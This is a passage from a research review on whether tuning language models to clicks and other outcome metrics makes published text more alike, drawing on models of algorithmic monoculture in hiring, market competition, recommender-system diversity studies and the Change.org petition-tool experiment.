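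Outcome tuning also uses far more data than the metaphor experiment, which included seven copies of a sandwich metaphor. Meta had 7 million pairs of ads, but used them to train the reward model, not AdLlama itself. The metaphor experiment is closer to Kuaishou's method, in which a model imitated successful notifications. If the same 0.7% threshold held there, an unfamiliar phrase would need to appear in about 7,000 of every million examples, which a popular phrase could easily do.

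Rewards can also make a rare kind of text common. This is consistent with the KL-penalised optimum, and it happened when a headline model trained on A/B tests began to overuse "shocking". Fortier and colleagues' single examples did not make uncommon metaphors common, so their experiment probably understates what outcome tuning can change.

However, most deployers start with a model that has already lost much of its variety. Preference training reduced Think's variety by only 4 points because instruction tuning had already reduced it by 62, and outcome tuning may likewise have little left to remove. It could even make models less alike if their audiences want different things. Peter and colleagues found that ClimateGPT, a model tuned for questions about climate, kept more of the pretrained models' range than general-purpose models did.

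### A direct test

Researchers could separate these causes by adding a third arm to the before-and-after test suggested for El and Zou's models. They would take Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints from just after instruction tuning and train three copies of each, one on clicks from a shared audience, one on the same data with the winners shuffled, and one on general preferences. Each copy would need the same amount of training and the same KL penalty, and all would describe the same products. Human-written listings for those products would serve as the baseline.

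If training on general preferences made the two models as similar as training on clicks did, the choice of metric would matter little. If training on the shuffled data did the same, any extra training would be enough to cause the similarity. Repeating all three versions from the pretrained models would show whether training on clicks can produce the similarity without instruction tuning.

Suppose the average similarity was 0.66 between people's listings and 0.75 between the two models' listings after instruction tuning. Further training raised the models' similarity to 0.76 with shuffled winners, 0.77 with general preferences and 0.79 with clicks. The click-trained models would be 0.13 above the human baseline. Of that, 0.09 would have been there before the deployers began, 0.01 would come from extra training and 0.03 from rewarding clicks. General preferences would have produced 0.01 of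 that 0.03, so only 0.02 would be specific to clicks.

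## When competitors gain from using the same model and when from being different

Even if that experiment showed that tuning to clicks makes listings more alike, the effect could fade if shops lost customers by sounding like their rivals, because they would then have a reason to change their models. Premise 4 says that neither competition nor differences between audiences will undo the convergence. Audiences with different tastes can lead to different tuned models, but many firms compete for the same audience. Most of the theory on whether such firms gain from using the same tool comes from research on hiring, where employers can rank applicants with the same software.

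### A better algorithm and worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) ask whether firms always choose better when they all adopt a more accurate tool. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that a vendor offers to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make separate mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

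Suppose only one of three candidates is good. A recruiter ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over the cases where it hires first and where it hires second.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
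| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm improves its chances by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with a 42.5% chance each, although each would have had 44% if neither had.

The loss comes from the second hire. If the first firm used the algorithm and hired a bad candidate, the good one is equally likely to be second or third on the algorithm's list, so a second firm using the same list hires the good candidate half the time. A recruiter who ranks the candidates separately picks the good one from the remaining two 70% of the time. The good candidate is hired most often when only one firm uses the algorithm, at 91% of the time, compared with 88% when neither firm uses it and 85% when both do. But that arrangement doesn't last, because the other firm gains by adopting the algorithm too.

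Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, this can happen no matter how accurate the recruiters are. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the runner-up on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. These conditions don't always hold. In Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. A much better algorithm also removes the problem. If the algorithm in the example ranked the good candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%, each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate would be 45% when both used it, slightly more than with recruiters.

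The losses in their worked cases are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case the loss is about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what firms get by each choosing for itself, if no candidate has a negative value and rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. In the three-candidate example, the ratio is only 1.07 (91% divided by 85%).

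### When every firm rejects the same person

A small average loss can hide a large loss for particular people, because an applicant whom one shared algorithm underrates may fail everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. Their measure is a ratio:

share of people whom every firm fails / share expected if the firms' failures were independent

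If three firms each reject 20% of applicants independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants should be rejected by all three. If the actual share is 4%, the ratio of actual to expected is 5. We divide by the expected share because strict or inaccurate firms will all reject some of the same people by chance.

Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same parts fail the same people more often. To test it, they used German credit records and US census data to train models that made different predictions about the same people. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate random batch. Sharing the records usually raised the ratio, while the models' error rates stayed almost the same.

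Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects on how often systems failed in the same cases. In a test of predicting whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from CLIP, a shared image model. Among the adapted models, those that kept CLIP's weights and trained only a final layer shared more failures than those that changed all the weights. In tests on text, failures also overlapped most when only the final layer was trained, but a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave about the same result as one that changed them all. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor guide to how alike two systems will be. So two firms that start from the same Qwen model could end up more or less alike depending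 on how they tune it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later tested outcome homogenization in real hiring, using 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics scored their play with models it had trained for particular positions. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the share would have been about 3%. The excess remained when the researchers used each position's own rejection rate instead. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any.

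For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms, which probably had few vendors in common. The share that failed everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The jobs and outcomes differed between the two datasets, so the shared vendor may not explain the whole contrast.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent decisions either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In a simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of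 applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. But all 20 firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

### What carries over to texts

Two employers with the same list of candidates are bound to compete for the same people, because only one firm can hire each candidate. But any number of firms can publish the same headline, so copying a rival's text hurts a firm only if readers respond less to the copy, which depends on the market.

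Some of the hiring research still applies. Firms that rely on the same judge can all overlook the same good option, and Kleinberg and Raghavan mention potential hit songs as an example. If every firm chose its headlines with Meta's reward model, which is only slightly better than guessing, a good headline that scored badly might never be used. Firms that ran their own tests would overlook different headlines.

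The homogenization ratio could also be based on how many readers find nothing that suits them. Suppose three shops' listings each lack technical details that 20% of shoppers want. If the gaps are independent, 0.8% of shoppers find no suitable listing. If all three listings fail the same shoppers, 20% find none, and the ratio is 25 (20% divided by 0.8%). This would show whether sameness leaves anyone worse off, which a similarity score can't do.

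### Four firms and two styles

Suppose four firms sell kettles to the same shoppers. Funny listings are worth 10 in total and technical listings 6, and the firms that use a style split its value equally. If all four write funny listings, each earns 2.5, and any of them could earn 6 by switching. After one switches, the other three earn 3.33 each. A second firm that switched would earn only 3, so the market settles with three firms writing funny listings and one writing technical ones.

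If firms don't have to split the value, each firm earns 10 from a funny listing no matter how many rivals write one. All four firms then write funny listings, and the technical style disappears even though some shoppers would have liked it.

When all four firms use the funny style, a firm leaves only if crowding has cut what each earns there from 10 to below 6. If crowding cuts it to 8, each firm earns less because the others use the same style, but none has a reason to change.

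When firms do split the value, a market with more rivals can support more styles. Of sixteen firms, ten would choose the funny style and six the technical one, each earning 1. If there were a third style worth 2, none of four firms would adopt it, but two of eighteen would.

### Competition between users of AI

Raghavan, who also co-wrote the hiring model, has worked out a general version of this argument. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) assumes that a kind of text worth d to a lone producer is worth less when several firms produce it. If C firms do, each one earns

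d / C^γ

where γ sets how much crowding hurts. At γ = 0 it does no harm, and at γ = 1 firms split the value equally. As γ grows without limit, a text comes to pay only if nobody else produces it. In the kettle example, the first firm leaves the funny style once γ exceeds about 0.37, because 10 / 4^0.37 is about 6.

Firms in this model draw their answers from an AI tool rather than choosing them directly. They can make the tool's choices more or less random but can't change how the tool ranks the answers. Suppose two firms use a tool that offers one answer worth 3 and another worth 2, and they split the value equally if they give the same answer. If the rival gives the better answer with probability p, a firm expects to earn 3(1 − p/2) from the better answer and 1 + p from the other. These are equal at p = 0.8, so each firm gives the better answer 80% of the time. Without competition, both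 would give it every time.

The variety is still less than ideal. If demand for each answer is fixed, the two firms together meet demand worth 3.6 on average at p = 0.8, but they would meet 3.8 if each gave the better answer only 60% of the time. Raghavan proves that this pattern holds generally. More rivals or a higher γ increases variety, but never beyond what is best for the market as a whole.

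#### Testing the theory with a word game

Raghavan tested these predictions with Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter. Under the usual rules, an answer scores only if it is valid and no other player gives it. For "fish" and S, "salmon" is valid, but another player might also give it, so "snapper" may be a better choice.

Six small, openly available models answered 25 combinations of letter and category. For each combination, Raghavan drew 2,000 answers from every model at each of many levels of randomness, and a seventh model judged whether they were valid. Raghavan used these samples to calculate which settings would score highest in games with up to 15 players. In the main calculations, players who gave the same answer split the point instead of losing it, a milder penalty than in the real game.

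A lone player does best with no randomness, and at that setting Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With more players, each did better by using more randomness, even though it produced more wrong answers, and Phi-3.5 overtook Llama 3.1. When players could pick either model, a lone player chose Llama, but in larger games a clear majority chose Phi. Llama's usual answer was good, but more randomness mostly added wrong answers, whereas Phi could produce more different valid ones. A shop that tests models on its own listings, without considering what rivals publish, could therefore pick the wrong one for a crowded market.

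Changing the model also changed the answers more than changing the prompt did. Raghavan tested each model with 11 prompts, some of which asked for creative answers, at three levels of randomness. A clustering program then grouped the 33 sets of answers from each model together without error. Switching models may make less difference among leading models, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and most of the 105 models in Parikh's one-word census named the same tree.

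In a second experiment, four image models designed app icons for a simulated customer, who picked the one closest to a real icon. The model that came closest on average didn't take the whole market, and the images became more varied as the number of producers grew.

Both experiments assume that similarity hurts, but Raghavan doesn't claim that it always does. Two teachers can set the same homework without harming each other, but if one posts the answers online, the other's students can copy them.

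#### When readers want different things

Competitors can also have reasons other than splitting to be different. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) considers platforms that choose among ready-made models and readers who go to whichever platform serves them best. In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of readers. The numbers are each model's quality score with each group.

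| | Score with group A | Score with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Model 2 is much better on average, but the platforms choose different models because Model 1 is slightly better for group A, and the platform that uses it wins that whole group. If Model 1 lost that small lead, both platforms would choose Model 2.

Having more models to choose from doesn't always help readers. In another example, adding a third model that served both groups well led both platforms to adopt it, and the average score that readers got fell from 0.85 to 0.84.

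Variety is also at risk when one group makes up most of the audience. A model's lead with that group may be as big as the largest gap between it and any other model in the other groups. In that case, every platform using that model is a stable outcome if the group makes up at least two-thirds of the audience. Firms competing for a mainstream audience could therefore keep the same model even though each wants to win readers from the others.

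### Does sameness cost advertisers anything?

The four-firm example depends on how much crowding reduces a style's value, and there is little evidence on this. The closest research concerns wear-out, the fall in an ad's effect as people see it again. Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, ran online experiments that randomly varied when people saw a product's ads. People were more likely to buy when the ads were spread out than when they came close together. According to Amazon Ads' *ad fatigue* guide, click-through rates are among the first measures to fall when an audience tires of an ad, though this is advice from a company that sells advertising, not an experimental result.

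Both sources are about repetition by one advertiser. People who are tired of one shop's funny kettle ad may also be tired of other funny kettle ads, or they may just want to see a different kettle. No study found so far measures how much rivals' similar texts reduce a firm's clicks, or how much a distinctive style protects a brand. A shopping site could test this by showing the same funny listing beside zero, one, two or three other funny ones and counting the clicks, with products and prices held fixed to isolate the effect of style.

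Crowding probably matters most when readers see the texts side by side, as on a page of search results, and less for emails that arrive on different days. It may hardly matter among shops that sell different products, such as boots and kettles, because customers don't choose between those products by comparing descriptions. These shops could all adopt the same format without taking sales from one another. Competition protects variety among rivals, but much of the sameness a reader notices may be between firms that don't compete.

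Even where crowding lowers returns, tuning moves a model away from the crowd only if its reward reflects the loss. A live A/B test can measure that loss because the customers in the test also see what rivals publish. A reward model trained on old clicks, like the one behind AdLlama, can't reflect it until someone retrains the model. In the kettle market, a firm whose reward model still scored funny listings at 10 would keep writing them while earning 2.5. Baidu updates one of its click predictors daily, which gives it more chances to adjust.

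Clicks may also fail to measure the benefits of a distinctive brand. A shopper might enjoy and click on a listing, forget which shop wrote it and buy from a rival a month later. A model tuned to clicks would still learn to write more listings like that one.

### Why rivals might still crowd together

Competition itself may produce sameness, according to an older argument. *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) describes two sellers on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Each seller gains by moving towards the other, because the customers behind it still have no closer seller.

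The street can represent a range of tastes. Suppose 100 shoppers are spread evenly from those who prefer plain listings (0) to those who prefer playful ones (100), and each clicks the closer of two listings. With listings at 25 and 75, each firm gets 50 clicks. If the plainer firm moves to 40, it wins every shopper up to 57.5, the midpoint between the two listings. Its rival then moves inwards too, and neither has a reason to stop until both are at 50. Each firm again gets 50 clicks, but the average distance between a shopper's taste and the nearest listing has doubled from 12.5 to 25. Hotelling applied the argument to the sweetness of cider and the platforms of US political parties, and concluded that buyers everywhere face "an excessive sameness".

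This seems to contradict Raghavan's finding that competition spreads firms out. The two models make different assumptions about customers who don't find what they want. Hotelling assumes they always buy from someone, so a firm that moves to the middle keeps the customers it moves away from. In Raghavan's main model, demand for one kind of text doesn't shift to another, so a firm can gain by supplying a style that others neglect.

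Hotelling saw that firms cluster less when customers can buy less. Suppose shoppers ignore any listing more than 25 points from their taste. With listings at 25 and 75, all 100 shoppers still click, and each firm gets 50 clicks. A firm that moves from 25 to 40 reaches only shoppers between 15 and 57.5, so it gets 42.5 clicks. The firms therefore stay apart, which in this case also suits the shoppers. More generally, Hotelling expected firms to stay closer together than is best for the public.

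Hotelling's sellers also set prices, and d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that this part of the argument fails. When the sellers are close together, each can take the whole market by undercutting the other, so no pair of prices is stable unless the sellers share the same spot, where both prices fall to zero. In a version of the model where the cost of distance rises with its square, the sellers move to opposite ends of the street to avoid a price war. Shops that sell the same kettle have a similar reason to make their listings different, since identical listings leave shoppers with little to compare except price. Free articles and social media posts have no price, so the version in which rivals meet in the middle may fit them better.

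But it fits only if dissatisfied readers stay. Someone who needs a kettle today will probably click on one of the listings, whatever their style, but someone scrolling through posts can close the app. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible where readers will settle for what is available or where firms that sound alike don't compete, and least plausible where readers compare texts side by side and leave if none suits them. Even then, a firm has to try the neglected style to discover that it succeeds, and a model tuned closely to the texts that did best last year may rarely write it.

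## Recommender systems and what they reward creators for making

A recommender system selects which videos, songs, products or posts each person sees, usually by predicting what that person will play, click or buy. Everyone who publishes on the platform therefore faces much the same outcome metric. Publishers were competing for clicks long before language models could write for them. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 warning by BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, that a change to Facebook's main feed was boosting junk and divisive content. In Poland, the same change led to more negative political messaging. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that musicians have altered the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify.

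Recommender systems are an older case that is mainly relevant to premise 4, because they show whether variety survives when many producers pursue the same metric for audiences with different tastes. They can't test premise 3 because they don't write anything.

### When a system learns from its own recommendations

Early research was mostly about audiences. For example, if an online bookshop puts the same thriller at the top of everyone's page, more people will buy it. The system then treats those purchases as evidence of taste and keeps recommending the thriller.

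Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop in communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and every user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the recommended list. The simulation multiplied the appeal of the item in place n by n^−0.8, or about 0.16 for tenth place. A user would therefore choose the top item over a tenth-placed one they expected to like six times as much.

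They compared four common ways of recommending:

- popularity, which ranks items by how many people have chosen them
- content filtering, which matches an item's attributes to the user's past choices
- social filtering, which relies on the choices of the user's friends
- matrix factorization, which infers tastes from patterns in everyone's choices

The similarity score for two users was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that either had chosen. Two people who each choose 20 items and have five in common score 5/35, or 0.14. People with similar tastes should like some of the same things, so the matched baseline was the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

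When the systems trained only once, the choices of users with similar tastes became slightly more alike than the baseline, then drifted back to it. Retraining at every step pushed the overlap in their choices above the baseline under all four methods, and the overlap kept growing without making users any more satisfied. Even randomly paired users became more alike, most of all under popularity-based recommendation and least under content filtering. The users who lost the most satisfaction were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Users' tastes were fixed, so the convergence came entirely from what the systems recommended.

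In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues adjusted the training data to account for the influence of past recommendations. This reduced the excess similarity and raised satisfaction, so the feedback loop is partly due to systems failing to correct for that influence. However, the simulated users had to pick something at every step, while real users can close the app.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone

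Each person's choices can become more varied while the choices of the population as a whole become less varied. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four people and four items. If the items are podcasts A, B, C and D, each person at first listens to a different one. A recommender then leads all four to listen to both A and B. Each person now hears two podcasts instead of one, but the effective number of podcasts across the group has fallen from four to two, and C and D have no listeners left.

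Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this pattern from a theoretical model in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009). In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017), Lee and Hosanagar looked for it in a field experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. Over two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly divided 1,138,238 visitors into three groups. One group saw products that buyers of the current item had also bought, another saw products that people who viewed the item had also viewed, and the largest group saw no recommendations.

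Both kinds of recommendation concentrated total sales, and the one based on purchases did so more. It raised the most popular product subcategory's share of purchases from 2.2% to 5.6%, and the top five's share from 10.0% to 14.5%. Individual shoppers' purchases did not clearly become less varied. Shoppers moved between more kinds of product, but many moved to the same ones. Film purchases matched the podcast example, with individuals buying from more genres while total sales concentrated. However, only 993 people bought a film, and most buyers on the site bought a single item, so there is little data on individual variety.

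Niche products also sold more with recommendations than without them, but their share of sales fell because popular products gained even more. This is homogenization by the strict definition, but the makers of niche products were better off.

### Later results from Spotify and Netflix

Holtz and colleagues found the reverse pattern on Spotify. Their spring 2019 experiment covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw ten podcasts that a model had picked mainly from their music listening. The other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

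The personalised recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.90%, reduced the variety of podcast categories each listener heard by 11.51%, and raised variety across listeners by 5.96%. The figure for individual variety is less reliable than the other two because it covers only people who played at least one podcast, and the recommendations affected who did.

Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with the retailer to different algorithms, settings and measures of variety. The control groups also differed, because the retailer's saw no recommendations while Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts, which already steers people towards the same few shows. A recommender can therefore appear to narrow or broaden culture depending on what it is compared with.

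In a much larger study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion song plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They gave every song an embedding based on the playlists it appeared in, then measured how tightly each listener's songs clustered. For most listeners, the songs an algorithm had chosen were more alike than the songs they had found themselves. People whose listening had broadened since July 2018 tended to have moved away from algorithmic picks.

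Among equally active users, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify and up to 35 points more likely to start paying for it. Variety may not be the cause, since keen music lovers might both explore more and stay longer. If variety is the cause, a recommender trained on immediate plays could slowly lose customers that one trained on a metric such as retention would have kept.

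Anderson and colleagues measured how narrow each person's listening was. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) examined whether different people listened to the same things, which Anderson's measure doesn't show. People who adopt Spotify hear more music, so any two of them are more likely to have some songs in common by chance. After adjusting for this, the study found that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike, and that the effect grew over time.

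The newest evidence comes from Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of viewing choices to data from two million US users and about 7,000 titles, and uses it to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its current recommender with a simpler one.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Variety of viewing |
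|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, which Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | Much lower |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | Much lower |
| Random titles | −16% | Hardly any higher |

By this estimate, the current system gives viewers almost as much variety as picking titles at random would, and far more than the older systems did. Matrix factorization and popularity-based recommendation are also two of the methods that made Chaney and colleagues' simulated users too alike, so the early warnings may have been right about the technology of the time.

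Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with a similar result in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. Between February and April 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for some of 8,559,252 subscribers and gave the rest 60 days of updates. The updates shifted both recommendations and viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on niche titles. People also watched more overall with the updates.

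Aridor and colleagues explain this by how much data each kind of title generates. When a system can't predict who would enjoy a title, it recommends a hit instead. Better algorithms can find a title's audience from fewer viewings. This helps moderately popular titles most, because hits already reach their audiences and niche titles still produce too little data.

All the researchers on both studies worked for Netflix at the time, except one who was a paid contractor on the first. The experiment also compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show how varied viewing would be without a recommender.

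### When creators specialise and when they don't

These studies treat the catalogue as given, but creators also respond to what a platform promotes. Jagadeesan and colleagues model creators who compete for recommendations. Each work is a list of numbers, such as its technical detail and its humour, and each reader has a weight for each quality. Multiplying the scores by the weights and adding up gives the work's value to that reader. The platform shows every reader the work with the highest value. A creator earns 1 for each reader won and pays a production cost of

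‖p‖^β

where ‖p‖ is the length of the work's list of numbers, treated as an arrow. The arrow's direction is the work's genre and its length is its quality. The exponent β sets how steeply costs rise.

Suppose half of a site's readers want only technical detail in a kettle review and the other half want only jokes. Each review has a score for detail and a score for jokes, and its production cost is the length of that score vector raised to the power β. A review that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other costs 1, so two separate reviews cost 2. A single review that scores 1 on both has length √2 and costs 2^(β/2), which is about 1.41 when β = 1 and 4 when β = 4. The single review costs the same as two separate ones when β = 2. At or below that value, a stable outcome exists in which every creator writes the same mixture of detail and jokes, while above it creators specialise.

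The threshold is higher when readers' tastes are closer together. For two equally large groups, it is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

where cos θ is the cosine similarity between the groups' tastes. A similarity of 0 gives 2, as in the kettle example, while 0.5 gives 4 and 0.9 gives 20. The number of creators doesn't enter the formula. In Raghavan's competition model, by contrast, extra rivals bring extra variety. Here a thousand creators can all settle on the genre that two would have chosen, and compete only on quality until none of them makes a profit. Specialists can stay profitable because they face less competition within their genre.

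AI writing tools could push this market toward a single genre or toward several. If a tool makes it easy to be both technical and funny, β falls and a single genre becomes more likely. But the model assumes that each creator makes only one work, while a business with a language model can easily write a separate version for each group.

Hron and colleagues study the platform's side of the problem. In their model, quality is fixed and creators choose only a genre. The platform doesn't always show the best match. If work i has a predicted value sᵢ for a reader, the chance that the reader sees it is

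exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

When τ is close to zero, the best match gets almost all the exposure. A larger τ spreads exposure more evenly, as happens when a platform explores by showing people works it is unsure about.

If ten creators all write mixed kettle reviews that score 0.7 with both groups of readers, each gets 10% of the exposure. One creator then switches to a purely technical review, which scores 1 with technical readers and 0 with the others. At τ = 0.1, that review gets 69% of the exposure among technical readers and almost none among the others, or about 35% overall. At τ = 1, it gets 13% among technical readers and 5% among the others, or about 9% overall, which is less than the creator had before switching.

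In this model, exploration discourages unusual work even though it gives such work more chances to be seen, because a creator who suits one group perfectly can no longer count on reaching it. Hron and colleagues checked the result with tastes estimated from real film ratings and music listening, and with 10 or 100 simulated creators. At τ = 1 the creators crowded together in every version, and at lower values they spread out. The simulated creators know exactly what audiences want, can make anything and are equally skilled, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its strength.

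A platform may also benefit from promoting work that viewers don't especially want. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) analyse an advertising-funded platform in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*. The platform's best policy includes recommending some content that viewers would be better off skipping, because the exposure encourages creators to keep producing. More able creators also reach audiences outside their own category. Creators on such a platform therefore respond to its need for new material as well as to viewers' tastes.

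### What creators have actually made

Recommenders' effects on creators are much harder to measure than their effects on viewers. Hron and colleagues give two reasons. A platform can easily show two groups of viewers different rankings, but separating creators into groups would require hiding their work from part of their audience. Creators also take time to adapt, often longer than a test lasts.

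The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Musicians on Spotify changed the structure of their songs in response to the platform's algorithm and payments, which suggests some convergence in form. For films, Jagadeesan and colleagues cite reports that personalisation led studios to make low-budget titles for specific audiences, and Aridor and colleagues cite research showing that medium-budget films have remained viable in the streaming era. Both suggest more variety in what studios make, so the effect could well differ between music and film.

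AI has since made it easy to produce posts in bulk for these platforms. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report from the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. They searched from Spain, Germany and Poland for topics such as health, history and Donald Trump, and two people independently judged whether each post contained AI-generated images or video. About a quarter of the TikTok results did, but far fewer of the Instagram results did. Accounts that specialise in automated AI content had posted more than 80% of the AI material in the TikTok results.

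The report describes accounts that post large numbers of AI-made videos in the hope that a few will go viral, a strategy the news site 404 Media has compared to trying every combination on a lock. If an account then makes more videos like the successful ones, it is doing by hand roughly what El and Zou did with rejection fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate winning messages. Several formats recurred in the results, including fake street interviews, politicians as toddlers and first-person views of historical events.

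Stanusch and colleagues did not test whether AI posts were more alike than human posts on the same topics, so their figures measure how common AI posts were, not whether they reduced variety. The share of AI posts may also be unusually high, because the researchers chose some hashtags for topics where AI images had already gone viral. They also studied search results instead of personalised feeds, which depend on what each user has watched before.

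A platform can act against repetition that threatens its service. In July 2025, YouTube updated its guidelines to better identify mass-produced and repetitious content.

### Selecting texts and writing them

The feedback loop is the finding that applies most directly to outcome tuning. When a firm retrains its model on clicks on text the model wrote, the model learns from choices it has already shaped, as a recommender does. The loop could be even tighter in outcome tuning. Chaney and colleagues' recommenders received ten new items at every step, whatever users had chosen, but a tuned model that stops writing technical listings gets no more data on how well they sell. A firm could avoid this by continuing to test listings that people write.

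A neglected work also remains available on a platform, whereas a listing that a tuned model never writes can't be found at all. Someone can search for podcast C, share a link to it or discover it years later, and a better algorithm may eventually bring it an audience, as Netflix's updates did for moderately popular titles.

Another difference is that modern recommenders personalise. They can send a thousand people to a thousand different films, so pursuing engagement need not favour any one film. A shop usually shows every visitor the same product description, and tuning favours whichever version gets the most clicks on average. In that respect, tuning works like a list of the most popular items, the method that did worst for variety in Chaney and colleagues' test of randomly paired users. If shops generated a different description for each visitor, Netflix's results would be a better guide.

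The comparison with recommender systems is weakest for firms that tune separately. When Facebook changes its feed, every publisher on Facebook faces the new rule at once. A wine shop and a bank that each train a model on their own emails share no such rule, and their models will converge only if their customers happen to reward the same writing. AdLlama is much closer to the platform case, since one reward model scores the text for all its advertisers.

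Separate firms may still share a ranking rule without choosing to. Shops that sell kettles on one marketplace each count their own clicks, but a listing gets few clicks if the marketplace puts it on the fifth page. If the marketplace favours long titles full of search terms, those titles will get more clicks for every shop, and every shop's model will learn to write them, even if shoppers would prefer shorter ones.

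## Evidence from what people write and publish

Premise 5 holds that outcome tuning affects enough of what people read and write to change the culture. This is hard to test directly because published text is seldom labelled with the model that wrote it, let alone with what the model's developer rewarded. Researchers have mostly studied the easier question of whether writing becomes more alike once many people can use AI. If general AI tools barely changed published writing, tuned ones would be unlikely to change it much either.

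### An AI tool on Change.org

The best evidence comes from the petition site Change.org. In 2023 the company added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. Users in the US, Britain and Canada had it from the start of October, but internal logistics delayed the Australian launch until late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used that eleven-week gap to estimate the tool's effect. Its dataset contains 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024, and its main estimates are based on about 279,000 of them.

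Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the median petition grew by 60 words in the three countries with the tool and by 6 words in Australia. Whatever lengthened the Australian petitions, such as a news event or people pasting in text from ChatGPT, presumably affected the other countries too, so the method subtracts those 6 words and attributes the remaining 54 to the tool. This works only if petitions in all four countries would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Corpus and colleagues checked the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool and found no significant difference in the countries' trends.

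| Feature | Before the tool | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words (49%) |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades (19%) |
| Share of different words in a 50-word stretch | 0.80 | +0.049 (6%) |
| Average cosine similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 (23%) |

The last two rows show that each petition's vocabulary became richer, from about 40 different words in a typical 50-word stretch to more than 42, while the petitions as a group became more alike. Both can happen if everyone gains the same extra words. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models generally make wording more varied but the underlying ideas more uniform. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. A researcher who measured only vocabulary could therefore miss homogenization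 or even report the opposite.

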